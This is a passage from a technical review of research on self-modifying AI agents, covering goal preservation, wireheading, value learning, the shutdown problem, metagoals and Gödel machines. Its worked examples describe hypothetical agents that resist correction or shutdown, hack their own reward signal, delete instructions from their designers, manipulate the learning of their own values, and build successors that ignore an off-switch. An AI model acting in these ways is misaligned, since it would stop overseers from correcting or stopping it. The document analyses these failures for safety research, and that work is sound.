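| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either | 5 or 0 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Refuses | 5 |

The ignorant agent values the rewrite at 5 because it assumes that its current policy will keep playing chess. If sending the command used up one move, the agent would value the rewrite at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and refuse, but only because of the lost move. If the command instead came with a small bonus, the agent would accept.

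Everitt and colleagues worry most about the hedonistic agent. After the rewrite, it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. They add that it might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and leave the exact conditions open. Their formula implies that the agent would object to anyone restoring the old utility function, because its expected value would fall from 10 to 5. A realistic agent that had a constant utility of 1 from the start would expect 10 whatever happened, so it would have no reason to resist.

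They suggest that reinforcement learning tends to produce hedonistic agents, because it builds agents to optimise their momentary utility at every step. They don't test this on any actual system.

### What a realistic agent may still change

Everitt and colleagues describe realistic agents as "essentially non-modifying". Such an agent may rewrite its code, but the new version will score just as well under the original utility function. It could install a faster program that plays the same moves, or switch between two equally good openings. It could also halve every score in its utility function, because this would not change its preferences. Unlike Hibbard's theorem, their theorem covers every optimal agent, however the agent breaks ties.

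The guarantee applies only to histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. If the agent never opens with its rook's pawn, it may install a successor that would resign after that opening. This does no harm in the model, but if a hardware fault or the agent's owner made that first move, the successor would lose the game.

The agent can also cheat without changing its utility function. The chess agent's utility is the reward in its latest percept, so it could alter the chess program to send a reward of 1 at every step. Its present utility function values this at 10, compared with 5 for honest play. A realistic agent that found this trick would use it and stop playing chess, even though its goal had not changed.

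Ring and Orseau study this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by giving agents a "delusion box" that lets them control their own inputs. They find that only the knowledge-seeking agent, of the same four types, still behaves as expected. Omohundro discusses a similar case, a chess robot that stores its number of wins in a register. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it can increase that number without winning. He recommends defining utility by what should happen in the world.

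Hibbard shows one way to do this, by calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world. In one of his examples, the agent can observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the variable's next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it can only guess and its average falls to 0.5, so it has a reason to keep its observations accurate.

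Hibbard demonstrates this with two simple examples but doesn't prove it for a general class of agents. He also notes that the result depends on the environment being partly random. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose nothing by deluding itself.

### Agents that make mistakes

The realistic agent always finds the best action, which no real agent can do in a complex environment. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider a slightly imperfect agent and calculate the most value it could lose from each of four kinds of error. They measure the loss at step t by the value still available from then on, without discounting it back to the start.

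| Source of error | Meaning | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of actions | Expected value is at most ε below the best possible | min( ε/γ^{t−1}, 1/(1 − γ) ) | 0.01 at the start, rising to 10 |
| Utility function | Every score is within ε of the correct one | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | Probabilities for the next percept are off by at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
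| Discount factor | The agent uses γ instead of a higher, correct γ\* | About (2γ\*^k − 1)/(1 − γ\*), with k = −1/log₂ γ | 8.5 |

The examples use ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so the most an agent could lose is 10. In the discount factor example, the correct value of γ is 0.95, so the most the agent could lose is 20.

An error of up to ε in the utility function can make a good option look worse by ε and a bad one look better by ε, so the agent can lose up to 2ε of utility per step. Errors in beliefs can cause larger losses because one wrong prediction may reduce utility at every later step.

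An agent that discounts too steeply gives up large future gains for smaller immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first seven steps carry slightly more than half the total weight. The agent therefore prefers getting utility 1 on each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards to getting nothing for seven steps and 1 on every step after that. At the correct discount factor of 0.95, the option it chooses is worth 6.0 and the one it rejects is worth 14.0.

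Self-modification does not make these errors in knowledge worse, however serious they are. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor still perfectly maximises expected value by that wrong standard. The theorem about realistic agents therefore applies to it, and every successor will be just as good by the same standard. For example, an agent whose utility function is off by 0.01 has no reason to replace it with one that would lead it to act differently.

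Errors in choosing actions can grow because the agent measures them in present value. A loss of D that begins n steps from now counts as only γⁿD today, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε today may accept a loss of ε/γⁿ at that later time.

| Steps ahead | Loss at that time that costs 0.01 today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 0.10 |
| 44 | 1.03 |
| 66 | All remaining value (at most 10) |

Losing all reward from 66 steps ahead onward reduces present value by at most 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ = 0.0096. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore install a successor that plays perfect chess for 66 steps and then permanently stops trying.

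A loss can also be acceptable because it is unlikely. Suppose a percept has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and the agent installs a successor that does everything wrong after that percept. The successor would lose up to 9 in that case, but the expected loss is at most 0.009. (Tětek and colleagues give a similar example, but their wording swaps the rare percept with the common one.) Their bound on errors in choosing actions therefore applies to the average loss, and the loss in a particular case can be much larger.

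Tětek and colleagues contrast this agent with one that cannot modify itself and is never more than ε below the best possible value, whatever has happened so far. That comparison partly assumes its conclusion. A fixed policy could also give up after 66 steps and look just as good at the start. The agent that cannot modify itself is safer because it has to stay within ε of the best possible value at every step. A self-modifying agent can avoid that requirement by installing a successor that doesn't meet it.

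A higher discount factor delays the problem. At 0.99, with a tolerance of 0.01, the agent can lose everything only from 917 steps ahead onward. But a higher discount factor also makes errors in the agent's beliefs much more dangerous. With ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss they cause rises from 1.65 out of a possible 10 to 99.5 out of a possible 100, although the true worst case may be only half of that. Tětek and colleagues note that adjusting the discount factor can sometimes improve the overall guarantee.

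If designers really value the future at a discount factor of 0.9, they need not worry about this, because the agent loses at most 0.01 by that standard. It is a problem if they care about the distant future but use a low discount factor to make the calculations manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think is more likely.

Their results describe the worst case and don't imply that a typical agent would deteriorate this way. They also leave out human correction. It remains open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, although its reasoning about those errors would also be imperfect.

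In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard points out that an agent with limited computing power cannot work out what it would do with more, because the calculation would require the extra power. He proposes an agent that learns from its own record instead. For each past action, the agent adds up the discounted utility since then and divides by 1 − γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps, to estimate the total over an unlimited future. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, three steps with a utility of 0.5 each add up to 1.355, and dividing by 0.271 gives an estimate of 5. The agent then looks for patterns that predict these totals. Hibbard compares this to predicting the strength of an improved chess program from the known relation between search depth and playing strength.

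This agent looks ahead only to its next action, so the proofs by Hibbard and by Everitt's group for forward-looking agents do not apply to it. It would refuse to rewrite its goal only if its past record led it to expect a low total afterwards. An agent that had never changed its goal might have little evidence either way.

### Agents with no stated utility function

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic value is defined as expected performance measured by the original utility function. Designers can use the theorem to decide how an agent should evaluate changes to itself, but not to determine whether an existing system evaluates them that way.

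Many systems don't calculate expected utility. When an OpenClaw agent edits SOUL.md, a language model writes the new text, and nothing in the setup compares the edit with a stored utility function. The agent might delete the instruction to tell the user about changes just to shorten the file, much as an ignorant agent might. In another session, it might refuse the same edit because of its consequences. We would have to test the agent to find out which it would do.

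Omohundro tries to close this gap by arguing that the threat of exploitation will lead capable agents to become utility maximisers. But he grants that an agent would remove its inconsistencies only if doing so did not take too many resources. The agent that travels between Memphis, New York and Chicago might never meet anyone who charges it for going in circles.

An agent that maximises a utility function may not be maximising the one its designers had in mind. Any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function, because Everitt and colleagues' construction scores 1 for each action that a given policy prescribes. The hedonistic chess agent that rewrites itself and stops playing acts just like a realistic agent whose goal all along was to stop playing at that point, so it can be described as having kept its goal. Predicting that an agent will keep its goal therefore tells us little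 without independent evidence of what the goal is.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. For example, a Mars rover that doesn't know a collision could damage its computer has no reason to steer around rocks to protect its goals. Everitt and colleagues hope to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn about such effects.

A realistic agent can also behave in ways its designers don't want. Suppose it is confident that one lever gives an average reward of 0.6 and another gives 0.5, and its designers have programmed it to pull the second lever a tenth of the time in case it is wrong. By its own estimate, this exploration lowers its average reward by 0.01 per step, so it would delete the instruction and might never discover that the second lever really gives 0.9. For the same reason, it would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake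 in its utility function.

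## What happens to goals that are meant to change?

A realistic agent keeps its utility function and resists anyone who tries to correct it. That is useful only if the function was right to begin with and still makes sense as the agent learns. But its designers may have chosen the wrong goal, or the agent may replace its model of the world with one that lacks the things its goal refers to.

A fixed goal can also make an agent do worse. London and Mohseni (2025) point out that the best arguments for maximising expected utility depend on the agent having stable values. They report that agents who refine their preferences systematically do better than naive maximisers, and that in bargaining this tends to benefit every party. Such a comparison requires a way to score an agent whose values have changed, and the models below do this differently.

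### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its classical model of physics defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may not refer to anything in the new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis.

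One way to avoid the crisis is to score only actions and observations, which stay the same when the agent's model changes, as Everitt and colleagues do. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of every next state, and a matrix A gives the probability of every observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each new state s a probability distribution over the old states r. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

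U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U_old(r)

To find φ, de Blanc also fits a map ψ in the other direction, and chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give roughly the new model's own prediction. He measures errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero if P and Q agree and large if Q gives a low probability to something likely under P. The total to minimise is

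Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(De Blanc writes φ⁻¹ for ψ. His printed formula also has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

He tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the second and third old cells. As intended, only the right end had a utility of 1. If the goal had been the second cell, the new second cell would have had a utility of 1 and the new middle cell a utility of 0.503.

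Now suppose one old state splits into two. A heating agent in a museum store has a model with two states, cold (utility 0) and warm (utility 1), and learns that warm air can be dry or humid. Its thermometer reads the same for both, and humidity has no effect on later temperatures. Whatever the agent does, each warm hour is dry with probability 0.7 and humid with probability 0.3. The best φ maps both new states to "warm", and the best ψ maps "warm" back to dry with probability 0.7 and to humid with probability 0.3. These maps make every term in the total zero, so no others can do better. Because dry and humid air both map to "warm", both get a utility of 1.

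This is a mistake if the designers wanted warmth to protect paintings that humidity ruins. The old utility function can't settle the matter. Suppose we ask only that its score for "warm" remain right on average. Any utilities *a* for dry air and *b* for humid air will then do, provided that

0.7a + 0.3b = 1

De Blanc's method gives 1 and 1, but 1.3 and 0.3 would fit equally well. The method uses only the structure of the two models, neither of which includes the designers' reason for wanting warmth.

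Other choices are arbitrary too. The formula gives all its terms equal weight, and the search can stop at different local optima. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. He suggests that, before switching the agent on, designers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, and changing its model would not require changing its goal.

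### Learning what the goal is

Dewey's value learner (2011) deals with a goal that the designers cannot state in advance. The agent considers many possible utility functions and has a rule, P(U | h), that gives each one a probability after any history *h*. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

where the first sum runs over the complete histories that might follow. The agent's estimate of its goal changes as it learns, but the rule for changing it stays as the designers set it.

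For example, suppose a chess agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that its owner wants it to win and a 0.4 probability that he wants close games. The agent can always win, which scores 1 if that is the right goal. Playing for close games scores 0.5 on average if that is the right goal, because they are harder to arrange. Playing for the wrong goal scores 0. Without asking, the agent should play to win, for an expected score of 0.6. If it asks and gets an honest answer, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so it should ask if asking lowers its score by less than 0.2.

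This agent scores each possible future by what it will have learned by then. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post on Dewey's proposal, distinguishes this from the hedonistic agent's similar-sounding mistake on the grounds that the updates are an abstract process, not a physical one. If the agent overwrote its stored goal, that would be one more event in its history, and the rule P(U | h) would determine whether the event counted as evidence.

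A bad rule can still tempt the agent. Suppose it can ask a leading question that always gets the answer "just win", and the rule takes every answer at face value. The agent then expects a score of 1, so it prefers the leading question to the honest one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies agents that manipulate their own learning in this way because they already have values while they learn new ones. One safeguard is to require that no action changes the probability the agent expects to end up with:

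Σ_h P(h | a) P(U | h) = P(U) for every action *a*

An answer the agent was certain to get must then leave the probability at 0.6, so the leading question is worth only 0.6. Armstrong reports that the problem is fully solvable for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but adds that this may be too restrictive.

Uncertainty about the goal can also make an agent accept being switched off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites the Off-Switch Game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the agent tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that is. Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting regardless has an expected value of 0.2, while letting the human stop the bad action has an expected value of 0.6, so the agent does not disable the switch. If it were certain that the action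 was good, it would gain nothing by letting the human intervene. As *Corrigibility Transformation* notes, the result assumes that the agent is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and getting an agent to do that is a difficult open problem.

Value learning also provides no way to correct the rule P(U | h) itself. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine designers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being switched off to stop it drugging them, because the designers object to the rule itself.

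### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. They study the crudest correction, a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. Its designers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may be flawed, and another, U_S, for shutting down. They want to combine these into a function U that meets five requirements:

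1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build successors and subagents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can give up 1 unit of normal utility to lower this chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9.

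| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

In the middle row, the agent leaves the button alone because the reward for a press equals the value of normal operation. But a fixed reward won't keep up with changes in that value. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, normal operation becomes worth more than the reward, and the agent again has a reason to prevent a press.

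Utility indifference adjusts the reward as circumstances change:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if someone does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here *o* is the observation. The correction f adds the value of U_N the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the value of U_S it expects after one. Each action a₁ therefore has expected utility E[U_N | no press; a₁] whether or not a press follows, so the agent won't sacrifice any expected utility to change the chance of a press. Its second action can't affect f, so after a press it chooses the action that maximizes expected U_S.

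The same correction removes any reason for the agent to pass the shutdown behaviour on to software it writes. If the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and software that obeys the button takes slightly more effort to write, the agent has a reason to leave that behaviour out.

| | Software that obeys | Software that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 9.9 | 10 |
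| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| U_S + f after a press | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button because f compensates it for all the harm this would do after a press. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the harm. The same applies when the agent rewrites its own code. LessWrong's wiki article *utility indifference* treats the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility as a warning sign. In the example, the minus sign turns a loss of 1,000 into a bonus.

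The flaw is hard to remove because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button will devote no resources to what happens afterwards. Soares and colleagues also reject the opposite extreme, an agent that puts preserving shutdown above everything else, because it might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

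Armstrong (2010) was more hopeful about self-modification in *Utility indifference*, an earlier version of the proposal. He made an agent indifferent to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that would set off explosives and destroy it. He expected such an agent to replace its utility function only with others that were also indifferent, unless it had some special reason not to, but he warned that this was not guaranteed. The two results are compatible. An indifferent agent has a reason to build indifferent successors, because it would consider guarding the button a waste of a successor's effort, but this gives it no reason to build successors that shut down.

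Utility indifference also gives the agent a reason to "manage the news". Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. Then, if the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they see the problem with successors as harder.

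Later work has narrowed the problem or claimed partial solutions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a proof that, for an agent maximising the discounted sum of its rewards, no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a certain class of environments. In these environments, one action replaces all later rewards with a large constant. The agent counts those rewards at face value, so the proof doesn't directly cover an agent that judges the future by its present utility function. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to meet every requirement except the one about successors, which it covers with an extension. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) excludes the repair and preservation of safety measures, and drops the ban on causing a shutdown because an agent heading for catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one. Narrower versions may be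 easier to solve, but the omitted part matters most for a self-modifying agent.

### Metagoals

Designers could let an agent revise its own goals within limits instead of waiting for people to correct it. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that unchangeable code would constrain a highly capable system, because its adaptable parts could work around the fixed ones or it could bribe someone to change them. He proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the agent's other goals may change.

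His metagoal for stability requires each change of goal to be smaller than the last. If G(t) is the goal at time t, N the time between comparisons and d a measure of distance between goals, then

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1

With c = 0.5 and a first change of size 1, the goal ends up less than 2 from where it started.

Goertzel wants a stronger result, that the agent as a whole settles into one statistical pattern. He describes the agent by a probability distribution over its states, because small differences can tip a decision either way even when the probabilities change smoothly. An operator F turns the distribution for one long interval into the distribution for the next. He argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average:

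E[ d(F(x), F(y)) ] ≤ c · d(x, y)

This doesn't follow, because the metagoal limits successive changes in one agent's goal, whereas a contraction brings any two agents' goals closer together. Suppose two agents start with goals at 0 and 10 on some scale, and each moves its goal up by 1, then 0.4, then 0.16 and so on. Both obey the metagoal with c = 0.5, but they end at about 1.67 and 11.67, still 10 apart. Designers also should not want F to be a contraction, because the agent would then end up with the same pattern of goals whatever goal they had given it.

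Goertzel presents the proofs as sketches and lists ways the argument could fail. The metagoal might be too weak compared with the agent's other goals, the agent might gradually work around it, or rare events might cause large changes. Random disturbances would stop the changes from shrinking to zero. Since the metagoal includes no comparison with the original goal, the remaining small changes could add up to a large drift.

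He also warns that the measure of distance might be badly chosen. Suppose the agent's goal includes a level of acceptable risk, x, and the distance between two levels is |2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ|. Moving from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 then counts as changes of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With c = 0.6, the agent could raise its accepted risk by one unit every period forever without breaking the rule. In more flexible versions, the agent may also change the metagoal and the measure of distance, as long as these changes shrink too. Goertzel analyses these versions with a fixed overall measure, but doesn't prove that changes which shrink by the agent's own measure also shrink by the fixed one.

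A second kind of metagoal, for moderated goal evolution, lets goals keep changing at a controlled pace. In one version, the agent estimates how much its goals could plausibly vary over an interval and brings this amount closer to a target. For example, if the target is 1 and the current amount is 5, the agent might reduce it to 3 and then to 2.

Another version caps each change at a size k and relies on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point under three conditions:

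- The set of possible distributions is compact, which roughly means that a finite number of examples can approximate all the others.
- The set is convex, so a mixture of two possible distributions is also possible.
- The operator F is continuous and keeps the agent within the set.

The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but the agent may never reach it. The rule x → −x on the interval from −1 to 1 satisfies the theorem's three conditions and has a fixed point at 0, but an agent that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Goertzel expects the agent to search for an approximate fixed point by simulating many versions of itself, which would take far more computing power than early systems are likely to have.

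### An agent that selects its own reward

An agent can also keep changing its goals under a fixed rule. In *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state *g*. The agent chooses *g* itself, using a "subjective function" that depends on its own internal state as well as on the world.

If the agent chose goals for their expected reward, it would keep picking the nearest easy one. Gershman has it maximise expected prediction error instead:

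U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

V is the discounted reward that the agent can really expect from state *s*, and V̂ is its current estimate of that reward. The formula comes from adding up the discounted prediction errors along the way, each of which is

δ_t = R_g(s_t) + γV̂_g(s_{t+1}) − V̂_g(s_t)

where R is the reward and γ the discount factor. All the estimates except the first cancel out. The table gives an example with γ = 0.9, in which each attempt ends at the goal.

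| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar door, one step away | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A new tower, five steps away | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| A sealed vault it cannot enter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent heads for the tower. Once it has learned the way, V̂ rises to 0.59, U falls to 0 and the agent looks for a new goal. It can't calculate U exactly in advance, because an agent that knew V would already have the right estimate. Instead, it has to learn which kinds of goals tend to turn out better than it estimated.

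Gershman argues that this function is hard to cheat. If the agent declared every state rewarding, V would be 10, but V̂ would soon catch up and U would return to 0. If it learned slowly to keep the errors large, it would get less reward. But an agent that can edit its own estimates could remember the way to the tower, reset V̂ to 0 after each visit, and gain 0.59 every time without exploring anything.

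Gershman also considers a mixed version, V − (1 − α)V̂, which still gives some weight to goals that the agent has mastered. This makes self-deception attractive again. With α = 0.1, the tower is worth 0.59 − 0.18 = 0.41, whereas a world in which everything is rewarding is worth 10 − 9 = 1, even after the estimate V̂ has risen to 10. He suggests that differences in α might explain why some people are more prone to self-deception than others.

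### Judging a new criterion

Each of these models lets something change but keeps a standard for judging the change.

| Model | What can change | What sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's translation | The world model and the utilities of its states | The rule for finding φ |
| Value learning | The estimate of the right utility function | The rule P(U \| h) |
| Utility indifference | Whether U_N or U_S guides the agent | The combined function U |
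| Goertzel's metagoals | Goals, and in some versions the metagoal and the measure of distance | The metagoal and measure in force at the time |
| Gershman's subjective function | The goal state | Expected prediction error |

An agent that also tried to change the standard would face what Koch calls the evaluative lock, because it would have to use either the old standard or some further one to authorise the change.

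Koch describes three ways a criterion can still change. The environment may alter it without any decision by the agent. The agent may commit to an experience whose effect on its preferences it can't predict, as people do when they make life-changing choices. Or an artificial agent may try the change on an isolated copy of itself, which gives it better information about the change, though it still judges the results by its present criterion.

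Judging a change by the new criterion would be no safeguard, because the chess agent's constant utility function would pass. Requiring approval under both criteria would be no stricter in that case than using the old criterion alone, because the constant function rates every option equally.

Using the old criterion each time lets designers know what the first change must satisfy, but it does not prevent drift over a long series of changes.

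People can also do the judging. This is the only option that allows deliberate correction of the agent's most basic standard, such as the rule that led Soares and colleagues' imagined agent to drug people. But people's standards may also be wrong, and the agent may influence them. It would be reasonable to let the agent revise its everyday goals under a fixed rule and leave changes to that rule to people. For this arrangement to last, the agent would have to be willing to take at least a small loss to build successors that accept correction, and an agent with utility indifference would not take any loss to do so.

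## Can an agent prove that a rewrite is an improvement?

A realistic agent refuses harmful rewrites because it can calculate the expected value of every option, which no real program has time to do. A program could instead look for a proof that one rewrite is worth making. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, called a Gödel machine, that may rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof search, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. In the common form, this proof requirement is the acceptance rule inside S.

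### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that share its running time. The problem solver acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites and builds its proofs from six kinds of axioms, which are statements accepted as true without proof.

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Unless a jump is due, the instruction pointer goes up by 1 at each step |
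| Rewards and costs | An input of "11" adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | The current input fully identifies the state of the environment |
| Arithmetic and probability | The usual rules for expected values |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory start as "010" |
| Utility | Utility is the expected total reward from now until the last step, T |

The axioms about the initial state describe the machine's own code. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

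The searcher runs many short programs that each try to write a proof. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, delete a line, or record the present contents of part of the memory as a fact. Since they have no other way to alter a proof, every line follows from the axioms and the recorded facts. They can also name a piece of code as the "switch program", which would carry out the rewrite. A final instruction checks whether the last line of the proof is the target theorem:

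u(s₁, Env) > u(s₀, Env)

Here u is the utility function and Env is the state of the environment at time t₁. The machine's state at t₁ is s₁ if it is about to run the switch program and s₀ if it is about to continue as before. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because the check takes time. If the check succeeds before t₁, the machine waits until t₁ and then runs the switch program.

### Why a proved switch is globally optimal

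The target theorem guards against taking the first improvement found and missing a better one. A machine that carries on as before also keeps searching, so the value of s₀ already accounts for every rewrite the searcher would find later and what the machine would lose by waiting for it.

Suppose the machine earns a reward of 1 per step. Rewrite A would raise this to 2 but delete the proof searcher. If the machine kept searching, it would find rewrite B after 100 steps and earn 3 per step from then on.

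| Steps left | Switch to A now | Keep searching | Is the target theorem true for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 + 2,700 = 2,800 | No |
| 150 | 300 | 100 + 150 = 250 | Yes |

If A left the searcher in place and B still arrived after 100 steps, switching to A with 1,000 steps left would earn 200 + 2,700 = 2,900. The target theorem would then be true, and the machine could take both improvements.

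Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that starting a proved switch has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine may still miss a far better program that its searcher would not have found in time. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a proof of higher utility also does not show that the machine can now solve a kind of problem that its resources previously ruled out.

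The value of s₁ includes whatever the rewritten machine does later, so one proof has to cover all the further rewrites that the first rewrite leads to. Schmidhuber considers this a strength of the design, because the machine needs no separate system to supervise how it improves itself. This also means the machine must reason about proofs it has not yet found, and Löb's theorem limits what it can conclude about them.

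### Proving a small rewrite

Suppose the machine often adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is at least 100, with a loop that takes one step per number. A candidate rewrite uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead, which takes three steps. Installing it takes 500 steps. The machine has to prove that:

1. The formula gives the same answer as the loop for every n that can occur. With 64-bit whole numbers this fails at n = 2³², because n(n + 1) becomes too large to store, although the sum itself would fit.
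2. The formula takes fewer steps on this hardware.
3. The switch program replaces the loop and leaves the rest of the code working.
4. The machine will use the formula often enough to repay the installation. Each use saves at least 97 steps, so six uses are enough.
5. The saved steps raise the expected reward. They might not, if the machine would only spend them waiting for its next input.
6. All of this holds at time t₁.

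The machine only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. That is feasible here because the new version can do everything the old one would have done, only sooner. Schmidhuber expects it to be easier to prove that such limited rewrites are useful than to prove the same of complete ones. He also describes a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, that lets the machine make any change it can prove won't lower its utility.

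The list doesn't include the time spent finding the proof. By t₁ that time is gone whether or not the machine switches, so the theorem requires the rewrite to make up only for the items on the list. If the search took 200,000 steps and the machine will use the formula 1,000 times, the rewrite takes 500 steps and saves at least 97,000, so the machine should make it. The search may still have taken more steps than the rewrite will save, since the machine would have to use the formula 2,068 times to guarantee a net saving after both the search and the rewrite. A Gödel machine could also search for its whole lifetime and find nothing. It can protect itself only by proving that it should give the searcher a smaller share of its time.

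### Four limits

Some real improvements cannot be proved. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Suppose a machine checks that each even number above 2 it receives is the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, deleting the check would safely speed up the machine, but the conjecture has no known proof and may have none from the machine's axioms. This limit rarely matters in practice. If the machine will only receive numbers below a million, it can test them all. Schmidhuber similarly points out that undecidability results concern infinitely many cases, while a real machine handles only a limited number.

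The time needed to find proofs matters much more. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of its time equal to a fixed probability P, so a program that needs f steps may finish only after about f/P steps of the search. Suppose the programming language has 64 equally likely instructions and the shortest program that writes the required proof is 20 instructions long. Then 1/P is 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶. Even if that program ran for only 1,000 steps, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second could take over 40 trillion years to find the proof.

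Schmidhuber calls this search asymptotically optimal because the factor 1/P stays the same however hard the tasks become. He hopes the machine will rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, but the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite. Designers could shorten the search by adding useful theorems as axioms, but he leaves open which ones.

False axioms can make a valid proof dangerous. Suppose the hardware axioms include the false assumption that memory changes only when the program writes to it. The machine can then prove that deleting its error-checking routine saves time and does no harm. Once it deletes the routine, the next memory fault may destroy the machine. The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false.

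False axioms can also contradict what the machine observes. If an axiom rules out temperatures above 30 degrees and the thermometer shows 31, the machine can add the reading to its proof and derive a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that axioms about probabilities avoid some of these contradictions, because an unlikely observation doesn't refute them. He thinks a probabilistic version may be the most realistic, since all hardware makes errors.

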